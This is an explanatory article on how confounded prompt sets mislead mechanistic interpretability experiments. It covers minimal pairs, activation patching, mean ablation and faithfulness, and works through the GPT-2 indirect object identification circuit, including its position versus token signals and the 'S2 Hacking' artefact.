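# Confounded prompt sets in mechanistic experiments and the design of minimal-pair controls

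## Prompt pairs, patching and what a confound is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled binary. In language models, researchers usually study one narrow behaviour at a time, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, or naming the city where a landmark stands. An experimenter writes a sentence frame with slots, fills the slots to produce hundreds of prompts, and then alters the model's internal values while it processes them to find which parts the behaviour depends on.

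In such an experiment, researchers draw a conclusion about a mechanism from results on a particular set of prompts. If the prompts in one condition also happen to be longer, or to put two names in a different order, researchers may mistake the effect of length or order for part of the mechanism. A feature of the prompts that causes this error is called a confound, as in medicine and psychology. Understanding how confounds arise requires some familiarity with the parts of a model and the main technique for intervening on them.

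### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, differs between models. Token positions are counted from 0, so if each word of "The book on the table" is one token, "book" is at position 1 and "table" is at position 4. At the last position, the model produces a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A fixed formula converts these scores into probabilities.

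Between input and output, the model carries a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream. The list begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds to those numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, the list has 768 numbers.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, mixes the contents of their residual streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. To "attend to" a word is to put a large weight on it. The MLP layer works on one position at a time, and its individual units are called neurons. To continue "The book on the table" with "is", the model needs information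 about "book" (position 1) at "table" (position 4), and only attention heads can move it there.

### Templates and minimal pairs

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) illustrates subject-verb agreement with two prompts, "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". Both fit the template "The [NOUN] on the [PLACE]", a sentence frame with slots. The subject's grammatical number is the target factor, the property whose processing the experiment is meant to explain. Anything else about a prompt that could affect the model, such as the choice of noun or the number of tokens, is a nuisance factor. The two prompts form a minimal pair because they differ in the target factor and as little else as English allows. One is the clean prompt, whose answer the experimenter wants to explain, and the other is the corrupted prompt, which changes the information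 needed for that answer.

Scoring prompts in pairs keeps a model from getting credit for always giving the same answer. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used public snapshots from the training of several Pythia models to test them on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". At training steps 256 and 512, the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, so on singular prompts alone they would have appeared to have learned agreement. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got both prompts right, and no model reached 2% through step 512.

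The usual measure of the answer is the logit difference, in this example the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". It equals the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so a value of 3 means that the model gives "is" about 20 times the probability of "are". (Where several verbs would fit, one can sum the logits of the singular forms and subtract those of the plural forms.) The subtraction cancels any effect that raises both logits equally, such as that of a component that only predicts that some verb comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, but they advise checking the two logits separately as well, because an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the logit of the wrong answer and so look like an improvement.

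### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces chosen internal values in one run of the model with values from another run. For example, the clean prompt could be "The book on the table" and the corrupted prompt could be "The books on the table".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the value of interest, for instance the output of one attention head at position 4.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, and when the computation reaches that head at position 4, overwrite its output with the saved value. Everything later in the model recomputes from there.
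3. Read off the logit difference at the end and compare it with the logit difference of the two unpatched runs.

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and that patching raises the corrupted prompt's difference to 0. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalize such results by dividing the change by the gap between the two prompts, which gives (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean logit difference, and a score of 0 means it had no effect. Zhang and Nanda also found that how an experimenter corrupts the prompt can change which parts of the model appear to matter.

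Repeating the procedure for every head, layer and position maps where the relevant information is. For English agreement, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that patching the residual stream at the subject noun in the early layers made the predicted verb switch number, and that head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect among the heads at the last position.

Putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can carry the subject's number alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either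 one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

### Mean ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Ablation means disabling part of a model to see whether the behaviour survives. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the model may never have encountered. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the reference set and keeps information that is constant. Averaging a head's output over an equal mix of singular and plural subjects therefore erases the subject's grammatical number but preserves, for example, the fact that the position held a noun. Averaging over singular subjects only would keep the information that the subject is singular,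 and the ablation would seem to show that the head has nothing to do with number. Wang and colleagues averaged separately within each template because the same position holds a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that the researcher claims carries out the task. Yao and colleagues report an unusually small one. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, 18 of the 131,072 MLP neurons and one of the 128 attention heads capture what they describe as the primary channel for agreement. They test the circuit with both interventions above. Mean ablation of the circuit should bring the preference for the right verb close to zero, and swapping in the circuit's values from the partner prompt should shift that preference about as much as changing the noun does.

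Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when the rest of the model is disabled. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The full model's average logit difference between the two names was 3.56. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit reduced it by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

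Wu and colleagues measure faithfulness as a ratio of changes. Suppose the full model's logit difference rises from −3 to +3, a change of 6, when the prompt changes from "books" to "book". If every connection outside the circuit is held at its "books" value while the circuit responds to "book", and the logit difference rises only to +2.4, the change is 5.4 and the faithfulness is 5.4/6 = 0.9. For agreement they mostly use probabilities instead of logits, but the arithmetic is the same. The ratio is unstable on pairs where the full model's output barely changes, because the denominator is close to zero. Both versions of faithfulness also depend on a choice of prompts, either the reference set for the averages or the corrupted partner.

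### What a confound is

Patching from prompt B into prompt A measures the effect of everything that differs between A and B at the patched location, even if the experimenter meant to test only the subject's grammatical number.

A head that carried the grammatical number of the nearest noun to the end of the prompt, regardless of the subject, would wrongly favour "are" after "The key to the cabinets". The results of patching such a head would depend entirely on the partner prompt.

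| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | What differs | Effect of patching the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book on the table | The books on the tables | both nouns | large |
| The book on the table | The books on the table | subject only | none |
| The book on the table | The book on the tables | second noun only | large |

An experimenter who used only pairs like the first would report that the head moves information about the subject's number. But each of those pairs changes two things at once, so the measured effect combines both, and more pairs of the same kind won't separate them. A confound is a nuisance factor that varies together with the target factor, so that the experiment cannot separate their effects and the experimenter may attribute to the target factor an effect that the nuisance factor caused.

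Sometimes grammar forces a nuisance factor to vary. One of the agreement templates of Wu and colleagues has the form "The [NOUN] that [VERB] the [NOUN]", as in "The author that likes the guard". Making "author" plural also requires changing "likes" to "like". The model could then predict the form of the next verb by matching it to the earlier verb, and patching would not distinguish that route from one that starts at the subject. A past-tense verb such as "helped", which has the same form in the singular and plural, would remove this difference.

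The second row of the table contains no confound, and its result correctly shows that the head does not carry the subject's number. But the head is active on both prompts and pushes the output towards "is" each time. The patch replaces the head's output with an identical one, so the map of effects shows nothing there. Heimersheim and Nanda give a factual example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that handle the difference between the two people, but misses any component that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

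A feature that is constant across the whole prompt set thus restricts the claim to prompts that share it, but does not corrupt the comparison as a feature that varies with the target does. Researchers usually leave this restriction unstated. In another template from Wu and colleagues, "The [NOUN] from the [NOUN]", the second noun is plural in both the clean and the corrupted prompt, whether the subject is singular or plural. Results from that template alone would not support any claim about singular second nouns.

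Older results on GPT-2 show that such restrictions can matter a good deal. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) tested verbs inside a relative clause, as in "The friend that the lawyers like", where the verb must agree with "lawyers" and not with "friend". When the first noun was singular, GPT-2 Medium's preference for the correct verb was only slightly weaker than in simple sentences. When the first noun was plural, the preference became much weaker for singular subjects and much stronger for plural ones. Someone who kept the first noun plural throughout would find a large asymmetry between singular and plural subjects and could not trace it to the first noun.

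Fixing one of the two failures can cause the other, because the easiest way to deal with a varying nuisance factor is to hold it constant. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which patches models as they interpret snippets of program code, openly accepts this trade-off. It uses closely matched sets of snippets with small, localized changes, states a preference for fewer confounds over greater variety, and limits its main claims to controlled conflicts of the kind the snippets contain. That seems the right way to handle a constant factor if one cannot vary it. The alternative is to vary the factor independently of the target, as Yao and colleagues did by balancing the numbers of both nouns across their 400 training pairs.

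### Four kinds of confound

**Lexical** confounds come from word choice. If "dog barks" is common in the training text and "dogs bark" is rare, a model may favour "barks" after "dog" because the phrase is frequent, and an experiment on number will partly measure the effect of that frequency. To control for such common word combinations, Finlayson and colleagues generated their prompts from a vocabulary and templates instead of sampling sentences from a corpus.

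**Positional** confounds come from where words appear in the prompt. In every prompt of the form "The book on the table", the subject is the second token, so a head that always attends to the second token would look like a head that finds subjects. Models do use position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how models retrieve one of several entities mentioned in a prompt, used pairs in which retrieval by position and retrieval by word would give different answers, and found signals of both. The order of the two names in the Mary and John prompts raises the same problem.

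**Token length** becomes a confound when one condition has more tokens than the other. The difference can affect the model directly, and it also disrupts patching. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) follows the usual practice of patching a head's saved output into the second run "at the corresponding sequence position". If the corrupted subject takes two tokens where the clean one takes one, every later word moves one position to the right, and a patch at position 4 inserts a value computed at "table" where the second run has "the". The result then mixes the effect of the target factor with damage from the misplaced value. *What's in a Name?* (2026) faced this problem when it replaced real drug names with invented ones, and kept only sets of prompts in which the names and the whole prompts had equal token counts. Token alignment is the condition that corresponding words occupy the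 same positions.

**Tokenization** can differ between words even when they have the same number of tokens. Two drug names can each have three tokens but be split in different places, so that a familiar ending such as "-olol" is a single token in one name and is broken up in the other. A component that responds to the intact ending would then seem to distinguish the drugs. The common precaution is to use only words that are single tokens. Yao and colleagues required this of their nouns and verbs in both singular and plural form. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) requires it of the key words in each item, under the tokenizer of the particular model, and also requires prompts of equal length. The precaution has a drawback of the kind already described. Single-token words are mostly common ones, so a prompt set made up of them holds word frequency roughly constant, and the finding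 may not extend to rare words that the model has to process as several tokens.

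## Indirect object identification: separating a name from its position

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a model has to avoid "John". It could avoid either the name that occurs twice or the position where that name first appeared, and on this prompt both methods give "Mary". Wang and colleagues encountered this confound in 2022 while tracing how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, and they built six sets of prompts to separate the two methods. They found that the model uses both and relies more on position. Later work showed that "position" still covered several different things.

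### The prompt set

The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the person who receives something is the indirect object of the sentence. The four positions that matter are IO, the indirect object's name ("Mary"); S1 and S2, the first and second mentions of the subject ("John"); and END, the last token of the prompt ("to").

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, among them these two:

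- Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to
- Friends [B] and [A] found a [OBJECT] at the [PLACE]. [B] gave it to

In two of the 15 templates, the pair have a long argument and one says something "to" the other, instead of giving an object. Every template is written in the name order BABA, with the repeated name first. Swapping the first two names gives ABBA, the order of the Mary and John sentence, and the prompt set contains both orders. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words.

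GPT-2 small is good at choosing between the two names in these prompts. Over 100,000 prompts, it scored IO above S 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The mean probability of IO was only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens. The experiments below explain how the model chooses between the two names, but they explain little about why it predicts a name at all.

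Every filler word is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary because mean ablation uses averages that only make sense if a position always holds the same kind of word. In "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", the repeated name is at position 10, counting from 0. In another template, which begins "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]" and ends the same way, the repeated name is at position 9 and "gave" is at position 10. An average over both templates at position 10 would mix outputs computed at a name with outputs computed at a verb. Inserting that average would remove information about which name was there and about whether the word was a name at all, and nobody could tell which loss had impaired the model's performance. Each template therefore has its own average. A two-token name would cause the same misalignment within a single template.

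For the reference set, Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so no single answer is right. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so averages over those prompts would have preserved that information and made a head that detects repetition look less important than it is.

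### The claimed circuit

Wang and colleagues summarize the mechanism in three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assign the steps to groups of attention heads and label each head by layer and head number, so 7.3 is head 3 of layer 7.

1. At S2, duplicate token heads attend back to S1 and record where it is. Induction heads do a similar job by a different route. In general an induction head continues a repeated pattern by looking up what followed the current word last time. Here these heads attend from S2 to the token just after S1, helped by earlier heads that copy information about each word one position to the right.
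2. At END, the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, and bring what they find there to the end of the prompt. Their output alters the queries of the name mover heads. A query is the vector with which a head selects the positions it attends to.
3. Also at END, the three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to IO with an average weight of 0.59 and raise the score of the name they attend to.

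There is fairly direct evidence that name mover heads copy names. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the weights that determine what the head writes, and checked which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five in more than 95% of cases for each name mover head, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The full circuit has 26 heads and achieves 87% of the model's logit difference. It includes heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight backup heads that take over the copying if the experimenter disables the name mover heads.

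Patching also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from S1. When Wang and colleagues replaced the effect of these four heads on the name movers' queries with values from the three-name prompts, attention moved from IO towards S1. This result does not show what information the S-inhibition heads use.

### Six sources for one patch

The obvious minimal pair changes one word. Keep "When Mary and John went to the store" and replace "John gave" with "Mary gave". Now patch the output of the four S-inhibition heads from the Mary prompt into the John prompt. The logit difference, still calculated as Mary minus John, falls from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". (The 3.55 is the unpatched baseline in this experiment.)

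The effect is very large, but it does not resolve the question because the prompt pair is confounded. Changing one word changes two facts that a model can compute from the prompt: the repeated name is now Mary instead of John, and it first appears as the first name in the prompt instead of the second. Either change could have caused the effect.

Wang and colleagues call the two candidates the token signal (which name to avoid) and the position signal (which place to avoid). They separated them with three transformations of the original prompts:

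- **Random names.** Replace both names with unrelated ones and keep the pattern. The position signal stays as it was, and the token signal now concerns a name that does not occur in the prompt under test.
- **Swap IO and S1.** Exchange the two names in the opening clause only. The repeated name is still John, but it now stands first, so only the position signal is inverted.
- **Replace S2 with IO.** This is the one-word change above, which inverts both signals.

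Combining the transformations pairs each of three token signals with each of two position signals. In the table, S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, while S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted one. The experimenter patches the heads' output from each example source into the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

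| Source of the patched values | S_pos | S_tok | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | 1 | 1 | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Tom …, Tom gave | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | 1 | −1 | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | −1 | 1 | −0.99 |
| When Tom and Anna …, Tom gave | −1 | 0 | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | −1 | −1 | −3.16 |

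When the token and position signals conflict, the output follows position. With the source "When John and Mary …, Mary gave", the patched heads carry "avoid Mary" and "avoid the second place", which is John's place in the prompt being patched. The logit difference still favors Mary by 1.77, or odds of about 6 to 1. With the source "When John and Mary …, John gave", the heads carry the correct name to avoid but the wrong place, and the logit difference favors John by 0.99. The token signal also affects the output, since at either value of S_pos the logit difference falls steadily as the name goes from original to unrelated to inverted.

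### From the table to a formula

Wang and colleagues approximate the six values by 2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok. Each value of the position signal occurs once with each value of the token signal, so a reader can average the two effects separately and recover both coefficients by hand.

For position, take half the difference between the two values that share a token signal:

- original name: (3.55 + 0.99) / 2 = 2.270
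- unrelated name: (2.45 + 1.96) / 2 = 2.205
- inverted name: (1.77 + 3.16) / 2 = 2.465

Their mean is 2.31. The token's value is half the difference between the original and the inverted name at each position signal, which gives (3.55 − 1.77) / 2 = 0.890 and (−0.99 + 3.16) / 2 = 1.085, with a mean of 0.99. This second calculation excludes the rows with unrelated names because S_tok is 0 there.

The separate estimates also support adding the two effects, because neither depends much on the other. The position effect is between 2.2 and 2.5 whatever the name, and the token effect is close to 1 whatever the position. Coding unrelated names as 0 is also reasonable. Averaged over the two position signals, the logit difference is 1.28 for the original name, 0.25 for an unrelated one and −0.70 for the inverted one, so the unrelated name falls near the middle.

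The formula does leave something out. It predicts 3.30, 2.31, 1.32, −1.32, −2.31 and −3.30, in the order of the table, and all six measured values lie above the prediction. A formula with no constant term has to predict an average of zero over these six conditions, whereas the measured average is 1.66 / 6, or about 0.28. A least-squares fit with an intercept is therefore

logit difference ≈ 0.28 + 2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok.

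The balanced design leaves the other two coefficients unchanged. The average error falls from 0.28 to 0.10, or from about 8% of the baseline to about 3%. (Wang and colleagues report 7% for their version.) The intercept is a slight preference for IO that remains when the signals from the four heads cancel out. It presumably comes from parts of the model that the patch did not touch, though they cannot be identified from this experiment. The intercept is too small to affect the ranking of the two signals, but it qualifies Wang and colleagues' statement that inverting both signals yields the opposite of the baseline, since the result is −3.16 rather than −3.55.

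Wang and colleagues also traced the position signal to its source. Patching the duplicate token heads and induction heads at S2 from prompts with altered position signals produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference seen when patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching the same heads from prompts with different names in the same places produced less than 8% of that drop. These earlier heads therefore supply the position signal and very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads attend to S2 and could read the name directly from there.

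### What "position" means

A position signal might encode a token's absolute position in the sequence, its distance from another token, or its role in a phrase. Wang and colleagues tested absolute position by patching the S-inhibition heads with activations from prompts with longer openings, which moved every name later but kept the distance from S1 to S2 the same. If the heads carried a signal such as "avoid position 4", a source prompt with S1 at position 9 should have made the name movers avoid the wrong word. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after, which is good evidence against absolute position.

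From this they expected most of the signal to be about relative position, the distance between S1 and S2. The test could not show that, because it held the distance constant. The six datasets could not show it either, because swapping the names changes the distance, the order of mention and the side of the word "and" on which the repeated name stands. In the first template above, for example, S1 is 8 tokens before S2 when the repeated name comes first and 6 tokens before it when the repeated name comes second. The experiment had separated the name from its position but left these three versions of "position" confounded. Wang and colleagues said they had no complete answer about the position signal, and named the question as one of the most interesting to pursue.

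In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of layer 5 in GPT-2 small, where one of the induction heads sits. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry, or feature, has a recognizable meaning. They removed the features one at a time while the model processed indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Removing any one of three features had a noticeable effect. They then examined the text that activates these three, and all of them seemed to be active on repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

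That suggested a hypothesis they could test without the autoencoder. They wrote source prompts with different names, filler text at the start (such as "It was a nice day") and more filler between S1 and S2. This changed the token signal, the absolute positions and the distance between S1 and S2, and preserved only whether the repeated name had come before or after "and". They then patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 from these prompts. The model kept 93% of its normal logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the logit difference with those outputs set to zero. In a second experiment, they replaced only "and" with "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

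A source prompt that shared almost nothing with the original therefore did little harm, while one that differed by a single word did a great deal. The 93% rules out distance as the main carrier of the signal. Kissane and colleagues conclude from the 43% that GPT-2 does not simply register "the second name in the sentence", and they seem right that this could not explain most of the signal. But 43% is well above zero, so some of the signal may reflect order of mention, or GPT-2 may treat "alongside" as a weak form of "and". One replacement word cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing several connectives, such as "with", "plus" and a comma, would give a better idea.

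All 15 original templates join the two names with "and", so comparing prompts built from them could not have revealed that the mechanism depends on that word. Kissane and colleagues noticed the dependence by looking at text from outside the templates and then writing prompts that the templates could not generate.

Every prompt also mentions exactly one of the two names twice, makes the repeated name the subject of the last clause, and ends in "to". GPT-2 might therefore be avoiding either the repeated name or the subject, and distinguishing the two requires prompts that repeat the indirect object as well. The table also pools the ABBA and BABA orders, so its averages can't show whether the model handles them differently.

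### Repetitions of the experiment

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, repeats the patching experiment on GPT-2 small with a larger prompt set of 43 templates, 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects. It leaves out the unrelated names and keeps the four combinations of original and inverted signals. The resulting fit is 0.048 + 2.005·S_pos + 0.768·S_tok. The position coefficient is again the larger one, by a factor of 2.6 compared with 2.3 in the original experiment, so the ranking doesn't depend on the original 15 templates. The intercept fell nearly to zero. Leaving out the unrelated names doesn't explain this drop, because the other four values in the 2022 table average 0.29. The small preference for IO may come from the original prompts rather than the model.

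They also tested whether particular heads carry particular signals, which Wang and colleagues had not attempted. They patched different subsets of the four S-inhibition heads and compared the results with the formula's predictions. They assigned the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal to head 8.10. But for the token signal, head 8.10 has a mean squared error of 2.82 and head 7.9 alone has 2.80, so the errors give no reason to prefer either head.

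A trained method that uses directions within the heads' outputs, instead of whole heads, lowered the errors to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the token. These still correspond to a typical miss of about 1.5 logits, on a task where the formula predicts 2.8 for an unpatched prompt. Some of the remaining error comes from failing to isolate the signals, and some must come from ordinary variation between prompts. The formula describes the average over many prompts much better than it describes any single prompt.

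There is much less evidence on other models. Mueller and colleagues include Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B in their benchmark and test methods for finding IOI circuits in these models, but they leave separating position from token there to future submissions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists three S-inhibition heads in Pythia-160M and describes them as combining token identity with positional information. This agrees qualitatively with GPT-2, but the paper does not quantify either part. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that the IOI circuit varies mostly with name order in GPT-2 and mostly with wording in Pythia, which is a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 ratio carries over.

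Xu (2026) gives a stronger reason in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. He compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on 500 prompts from one template, half in each name order, using 42 names that are single tokens in all three tokenizers. In each model, he mean-ablated the five heads that best fit the S-inhibition pattern of attending from END to the subject's name. The share of prompts on which the right name was the model's top choice fell by 33 percentage points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo. It barely changed in OLMoE, although the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Ablating Pythia's previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, lowered this share by 82 points.

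Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the indirect object on only 57% of his prompts and concludes that it does not solve the task. Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, and Mueller and colleagues measured 92% accuracy on their own prompts. The choice of names cannot explain such a large discrepancy, which makes Xu's contrast between GPT-2 and the larger models unreliable. His comparison of the three larger models with one another does not depend on the GPT-2 figure.

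Xu did not separate the token signal from the position signal. The six kinds of source prompt would be easy to build for any model whose tokenizer keeps the names whole. Deciding which heads to patch would be harder, because the importance of the heads that attend to the subject varies across his three models, and in Pythia 1B other heads matter more.

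## When the correct name is also repeated

In every standard IOI prompt, the repeated name is the subject of the last clause, so GPT-2 could be avoiding either the repeated name or the subject. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues define the rule as predicting the name that is not the subject of the last clause, but the three-step algorithm they attribute to GPT-2 small depends only on which name is repeated.

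A model can apply the repetition rule without any grammar, but it needs some grammar to find the subject of a clause and apply the subject rule. When a prompt also repeats "Mary", the repetition rule discards both names and gives no answer, while the subject rule still gives "Mary".

### What a fixed template requires

A very small model can solve a fixed template without applying either rule as stated. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, a separator, and the other name, which the model has to predict. With six names there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences. A model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP layers solved the task perfectly, while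 a model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%.

In the successful model, one head attends about equally to the two opening names and raises the scores of both. The other head puts about half of its attention on the repeated name, and its output raises the correct name and lowers the incorrect one. If each name stands for the direction in the residual stream that raises its score, the two outputs add up roughly as follows:

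(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The real outputs only approximate this, since the second head also writes a little in the direction of the sum.

The circuit claimed for GPT-2 first records at S2 that the name is a repetition, and later heads use that record at END. A one-layer model cannot work this way, because when its heads read the position of the repeated name, that position holds only the name and its place in the sequence. The model can still succeed by lowering the score of whichever name stands just before the separator. The template's fixed order helps it do this. When Adhikari trained the same architecture without information about position, accuracy was only about 70%.

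Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score is no evidence that the procedure would work on a new name or a new order. The result also doesn't suggest that GPT-2 uses the same shortcut. GPT-2 learned from ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues found that its duplicate token heads also attend to repetitions in sequences of random tokens. But the result does mean that high accuracy on a template is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because the template permits several. An experimenter has to distinguish between them with interventions or with prompts that break the template's regularities.

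### A sentence about Mary

Wang and colleagues broke one of these regularities themselves. Between the opening of the prompt and the last clause, they inserted one of five short sentences about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", "Mary was tired" or "Mary enjoyed being with a friend". In a control set, the inserted sentence was about John instead, so that John occurred three times and Mary once.

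| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of IO | Share of prompts where S scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Added sentence about S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Added sentence about IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Neither rule predicts the last row. If GPT-2 discarded every repeated name, it would have no basis for choosing, and the logit difference should be close to zero. If it avoided the subject of the last clause, the added sentence should make no difference. Instead, the model kept about a third of its original logit difference, and the odds in favor of Mary fell from about 35 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1.

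The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra sentence impairs the model. An added sentence lengthens the prompt and moves the opening names further from the end by putting another clause between them and "John gave". The control prompts share these features, but the model did slightly better on them than on the standard prompts. The drop therefore depends on which name the added sentence contains.

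Repetition alone may not explain the drop. In "Mary had a good day", Mary is also the subject of a clause, so a model that tends not to predict recent subjects would also do worse. The control adds a third "John", which may strengthen the signal against predicting John and could hide some harm from the extra sentence. A sentence about someone else, such as "Kate had a good day", would be a better baseline for the effect of adding a sentence because it leaves the counts of both names unchanged.

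Wang and colleagues found that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads, which normally attend from END to S2, also attended to the second "Mary". This fits a mechanism that responds to repetition, but they did not trace it further, because neither the standard prompts nor their three-name reference prompts contain a second mention of the indirect object.

### S2 Hacking

A 2024 follow-up study tested whether the published circuit still accounts for GPT-2 small's behavior on prompts that also repeat the correct name. The indirect object occurs twice in one variant of the task, DoubleIO, and three times in the other, TripleIO. The published algorithm should fail completely on both.

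| Variant | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference is more than twice that of the model it should explain. The full model still favours the indirect object on these prompts, even though that name now occurs more often than the subject's, so GPT-2 cannot simply be avoiding the most frequent name.

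The researchers traced the circuit's advantage to an effect they named S2 Hacking. It arises from the way an experimenter isolates a circuit. With Mary as the indirect object and John as the subject, it works like this:

1. The circuit is a list of heads at particular positions. The duplicate token heads and induction heads are on the list only at S2, the second "John".
2. To test the circuit, the experimenter replaces the output of every head that is not on the list, at every position, with an average over reference prompts in which no name repeats. This includes the output of the duplicate token heads at the second "Mary". In the full model, that output records that "Mary" has occurred before. The average contains no such record.
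3. At END, the S-inhibition heads attend to earlier positions. In the full model they can pick up a record of repetition from the second "Mary" and another from the second "John". In the isolated circuit, only the record at "John" remains.
4. The name mover heads therefore receive a strong signal to avoid John and little or none to avoid Mary. They copy "Mary" with less interference than in the full model.

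The hard part of these prompts is working out which of two repeated names to avoid. The experimenter has already settled that by labelling one position as S2 and disabling the detection of repetition everywhere else, so the circuit's success is an artefact of the setup.

The numbers fit this account. A third "Mary" gives the full model one more misleading record and lowers its logit difference by 0.9, but the circuit's logit difference does not fall because the experimenter has removed that record too. The isolated circuit had a logit difference of 3.10 in the original experiment, close to its values on both variants. One route for interference probably remains, since the S-inhibition heads could still read the name itself at the second "Mary". In the patching experiments on these heads, the name had less than half the effect of the position, so interference from this route should be modest.

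The original prompts could not have revealed any of this. In a standard prompt the second "John" is the only repeated name, so the duplicate token heads have no repetition to record at other positions, and disabling them at those positions removes nothing that could mislead the model. The circuit's 87% on those prompts is therefore compatible with S2 Hacking.

A faithfulness score above 1 is not enough to establish S2 Hacking, however. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, obtained scores above 1 on standard IOI prompts by changing the ablation. Wang and colleagues had replaced the whole output of each head outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the individual connections outside the circuit, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 1. They regard this ablation as the best representation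 of the original hypothesis. Scores were also consistently higher when the ablation distinguished between token positions than when it treated them all alike, so the choice of positions may raise a circuit's score even without a second "Mary".

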